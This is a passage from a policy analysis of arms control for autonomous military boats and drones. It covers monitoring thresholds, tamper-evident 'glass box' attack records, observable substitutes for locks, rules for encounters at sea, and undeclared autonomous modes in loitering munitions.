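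The minimum level of monitoring comes from an inequality. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in one short period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *R* be what the cheat loses if the agreement collapses, *G* what it gains if the arming succeeds, and *k* the cost of trying. In simplified notation, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

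Suppose *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and cheating costs nothing. Monitoring then has to catch at least one attempt in three if λ is 0.1, and at least three in four if λ is 0.2. States that can cheat quickly therefore need closer monitoring, and a navy can unlock a boat in minutes at almost no cost.

Coe and Vaynman's model probably understates the difficulty for locks. It assumes that arming usually takes many periods, which gives the other side time to respond, and that everyone knows at once when arming has succeeded. But a rival might not discover that the boats had been unlocked until one of them fired.

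One of Coe and Vaynman's main examples is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though they could have helped to prove this. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. He may also have wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, so that fear may not fully explain the obstruction. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers could limit their largest warships without admitting inspectors, because each could count the others' ships through espionage.

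Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, applied similar reasoning to 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an outsider could tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses used the technology, since inspectors of a widely used technology may see many unrelated secrets. Recent drones, cyber weapons and satellites were all widely used, and their military uses were hard to tell from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and found that governments had failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in it. Two settings of the same boat are even harder to tell apart than a military drone and a civilian one.

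### Records that inspectors could check after an attack

Gubrud and Altmann did not try to prove that a weapon lacked an autonomous mode. They proposed a system that would show, after an attack, whether a person had controlled it:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the console saves what the operator saw, the commands it received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A camera records the operator's hands on the controls.
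2. A recorder called a "glass box", whose design is public, computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the record. The box stores the hash with the time of the order.
3. The console's box sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon.
4. The weapon's box detects the shot, notes the time and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
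5. Inspectors from an international organization periodically download the hashes and check that the boxes work. The state that owns the weapon keeps the full records.

The inspectors would normally hold only hashes of the records, which are meaningless strings of characters, so a thief who stole their database would learn nothing useful. If another country claimed that an attack had been autonomous, the organization could ask the owner for the record of that attack. The owner could reveal selected parts of it, and the organization could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered them.

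Suppose the patrol boat sinks a destroyer and its owner says an operator ordered the attack. The owner would have to produce a record matching a hash that the console issued before the shot and the boat also received. The owner could not forge the record afterward without defeating both boxes.

Gubrud and Altmann call the system a sketch and acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the console made it, but the record could have been false from the start. A genuine video of an operator pressing a button cannot show whether he thought about the target or just accepted the machine's choice. If the destroyer's escorts sink the boat, its box may be lost too.

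For a peacetime lock, the biggest gap in these records is that they don't show whether the boat's hunting mode was locked before the attack. A boat with that mode unlocked can still carry out an attack that an operator orders, and the record of that attack would show nothing wrong. A boat that has not fired produces no attack record, so a rival could get no reassurance from the system in the days before a possible war.

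Engineers could also make the glass box number and record every change between locked and unlocked. Inspectors would notice a missing number, and might discover months later that a navy had been unlocking boats in peacetime. To help in a crisis, the box would have to report each change immediately, but a navy under attack would not want to alert its enemy each time it unlocked a boat.

The records could also make a mistake look worse. If an operator misidentified the destroyer, the records would prove that a person had ordered the attack. If the boat had fired by itself, the absence of a recorded order would support its owner's claim of a malfunction, though the rival might suspect that the order came from a secret console. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest that governments share test results for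 military AI. They argue that a government that blamed an incident on a flaw would be more readily believed if it had disclosed the flaw beforehand. Their proposal mainly concerns language models, and a navy would be reluctant to publish faults that an enemy could exploit.

### What a rival could see instead

Governments have sometimes solved this kind of problem by making weapons easier to tell apart. According to Vaynman and Volpe, Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites in the early 1960s. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were mostly in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American satellites could tell them apart, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles without inspections.

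According to CNAS's 2024 report, a rival can often check an uncrewed craft's position, movements, markings and radio broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed. A navy could use these features as a proxy for whether the craft's autonomous modes are locked.

| Substitute | What the rival could check | How the owner could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave missiles ashore during patrols | Whether the launchers are empty, if they are open | Hide missiles in closed launchers |
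| Store a part that the hunting mode needs in a guarded depot | The number of parts and their seals, with inspectors at the depot | Make extra copies of the part |
| Install the hunting software only on boats with a distinctive hull | Which type of boat is present | Install it secretly on other boats |
| Use lights, paint or a radio signal to mean "locked" | The signal | Leave the signal on after unlocking |
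| Give notice before unlocking | Whether notice came before an attack | Attack without notice |
| Keep the boats out of an agreed area | Their position, by radar or satellite | Send boats that are hard to detect |

Substitutes are most convincing when the rival can see what makes the boat dangerous. CNAS's 2021 report, by Horowitz and Scharre, gives the example of a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath. A light meaning "locked" is less believable because the owner can leave it on even when the weapons are unlocked. The report adds that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated weapons, so a foreign crew could easily misread a signal about them.

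Removing the missiles is more convincing, but it also prevents attacks that an operator approves. The patrol boat could no longer shoot back at all, which is a lot to give up to prove that it will not shoot by itself. Lamberth and Scharre describe a similar trade-off for small drones, in which governments would ban all armed ones instead of trying to identify the autonomous ones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, including missiles that might have carried conventional warheads.

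Keeping the missing part in a guarded depot would preserve more of the boat's abilities. If the part took two days to deliver and install, the rival could count on roughly two days' warning. But a memory card is easier to copy and hide than a missile, so the part should be large or difficult to make. The navy would also have to accept that an enemy could destroy the depot on the first morning of a war.

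Advance notice of unlocking is useful when neither side wants a surprise. A navy that planned to test its hunting mode could announce the dates and the area, and its rival would have less reason to mistake the test for preparations for war. But in a crisis, notice would give the other side time to unlock first, and a government planning an attack would not give any warning.

### Rules for encounters at sea

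Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how the craft behave near other forces, and could include information about deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. They prefer rules about behaviour because a foreign navy can watch a boat manoeuvre even if it cannot read the boat's code. The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions, according to CNAS's 2024 report, although Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s.

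A boat's compliance with these rules is limited evidence that its hunting mode is locked. The boat can keep its distance and answer radio calls for months with that mode unlocked, and an overnight update can change how it behaves.

The 2024 report recommends starting with a declaration by the United States and like-minded countries, then seeking a modest agreement with China and later a fuller one. It proposes standard signals and radio frequencies for uncrewed craft, and a way to indicate that operators have lost control of one. It also recommends that neither side interfere with the other's navigation sensors or control links. That last rule could do more to keep weapons locked in peacetime than any promise about settings, because a navy with working radio links has less reason to unlock early. The signal for lost control is riskier, since an enemy could learn from it that its jamming had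 worked.

Inspections look unlikely in any agreement with China. According to the 2024 report, Chinese experts tend to think that verification favours the stronger side and that trust should come first, whereas Western governments usually see verification as a way to build trust. In a later book, Vaynman argues that rivals who used to rely on informal understandings may turn to lightly monitored agreements when domestic politics creates uncertainty. An agreement on locks would probably have to be lightly monitored too.

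Four recent diplomatic steps gave neither the United States nor China a way to check the settings of the other's weapons. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen military talks and begin a dialogue on AI, Shoker and colleagues report. A year later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Hegseth said that he and China's defence minister had agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems. In February 2026 about a third of the countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

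The statement on nuclear weapons is the closest parallel to a promise to keep autonomous modes locked. It was fairly easy to make, because neither government seems to have wanted a machine to decide whether to wage nuclear war. Both governments have stronger military reasons to want autonomous boats and drones, so a similar promise about those would be harder to make and to believe.

### Weapons with an autonomous mode that nobody declares

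A promise to lock autonomous modes covers only the modes that a government admits to having. In *Loitering munitions*, an article on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, the war scholars Bode and Watts (2023) warn that some attack drones sold as operator-controlled may be able to attack without an operator. The Kargu-2's manufacturer advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before denying that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya. The chief executive of the American company that makes Switchblade drones has said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

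Bode and Watts note that most of the public information comes from manufacturers, who want to sell their weapons. The maker of the Kargu-2 may have exaggerated the weapon's autonomy to attract buyers, or played it down once autonomy became embarrassing. Bode and Watts say that armed forces do not appear to be using loitering munitions autonomously, but they expect that a country with a hidden autonomous mode might eventually use it to gain an advantage. A navy could keep its promise about 200 patrol boats while thousands of its "operator-controlled" drones contained a similar mode with no lock.

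Arms control negotiators could therefore judge a weapon by its most permissive setting, as campaigners did when they objected to the Spider munition's override. Negotiators would then not have to prove which setting is in use. But by that standard, almost any armed drone with a good camera and computer might count as autonomous, and a country would gain nothing in the negotiations by locking its weapons.

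American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle because a craft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The Americans said they would not use it that way but could not find a way to prove it. The talks failed, as did later attempts.

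Judging a weapon by its current setting would reward a country for locking it, but a rival would have to take the setting on trust. It might be better to judge the weapon by the most dangerous setting it could reach before the rival could notice and respond. A boat that a radio message could unlock would then count as autonomous, but one that needed a part from a depot two days away could count as locked if the rival could watch the depot. For preventing accidents, however, the current setting matters most, because a boat is less likely to attack the wrong ship when its autonomous mode is off.

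### A lock without outside proof

A navy can test its own locks, read its own code and punish officers who bypass the locks, so it does not need a treaty or a rival's trust to reduce the risk that its boats will sink the wrong ship. Horowitz and Scharre similarly argue that a country that wants firm human control of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons may not need to verify that others have it too.

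Countries rarely restrain themselves in war unless their enemies do too. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that states mostly obeyed the laws of war when their enemies did. A peacetime lock requires less restraint, because it opens when the fighting starts.

The navy would also have to decide whether to announce the lock. A rival that doesn't know about the lock cannot plan around it or be reassured by it. An announcement might reassure a government that already had some trust in the navy. A suspicious government could dismiss the announcement as a trick, or believe it and harass the boats more freely.

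A promise can also make an accident more dangerous. In August 1940, while Britain and Germany were still avoiding attacks on each other's cities, German bombers that had strayed off course hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both countries soon abandoned that restraint. If a government had promised that its boats were locked and one of them sank a destroyer by itself, the victim would have to decide whether the lock had failed or the promise had been a lie. A government could reduce this danger by promising only what others can observe, such as keeping its armed boats at least 30 miles from the other navy's ships, and using the lock as a safety measure without making promises about it.
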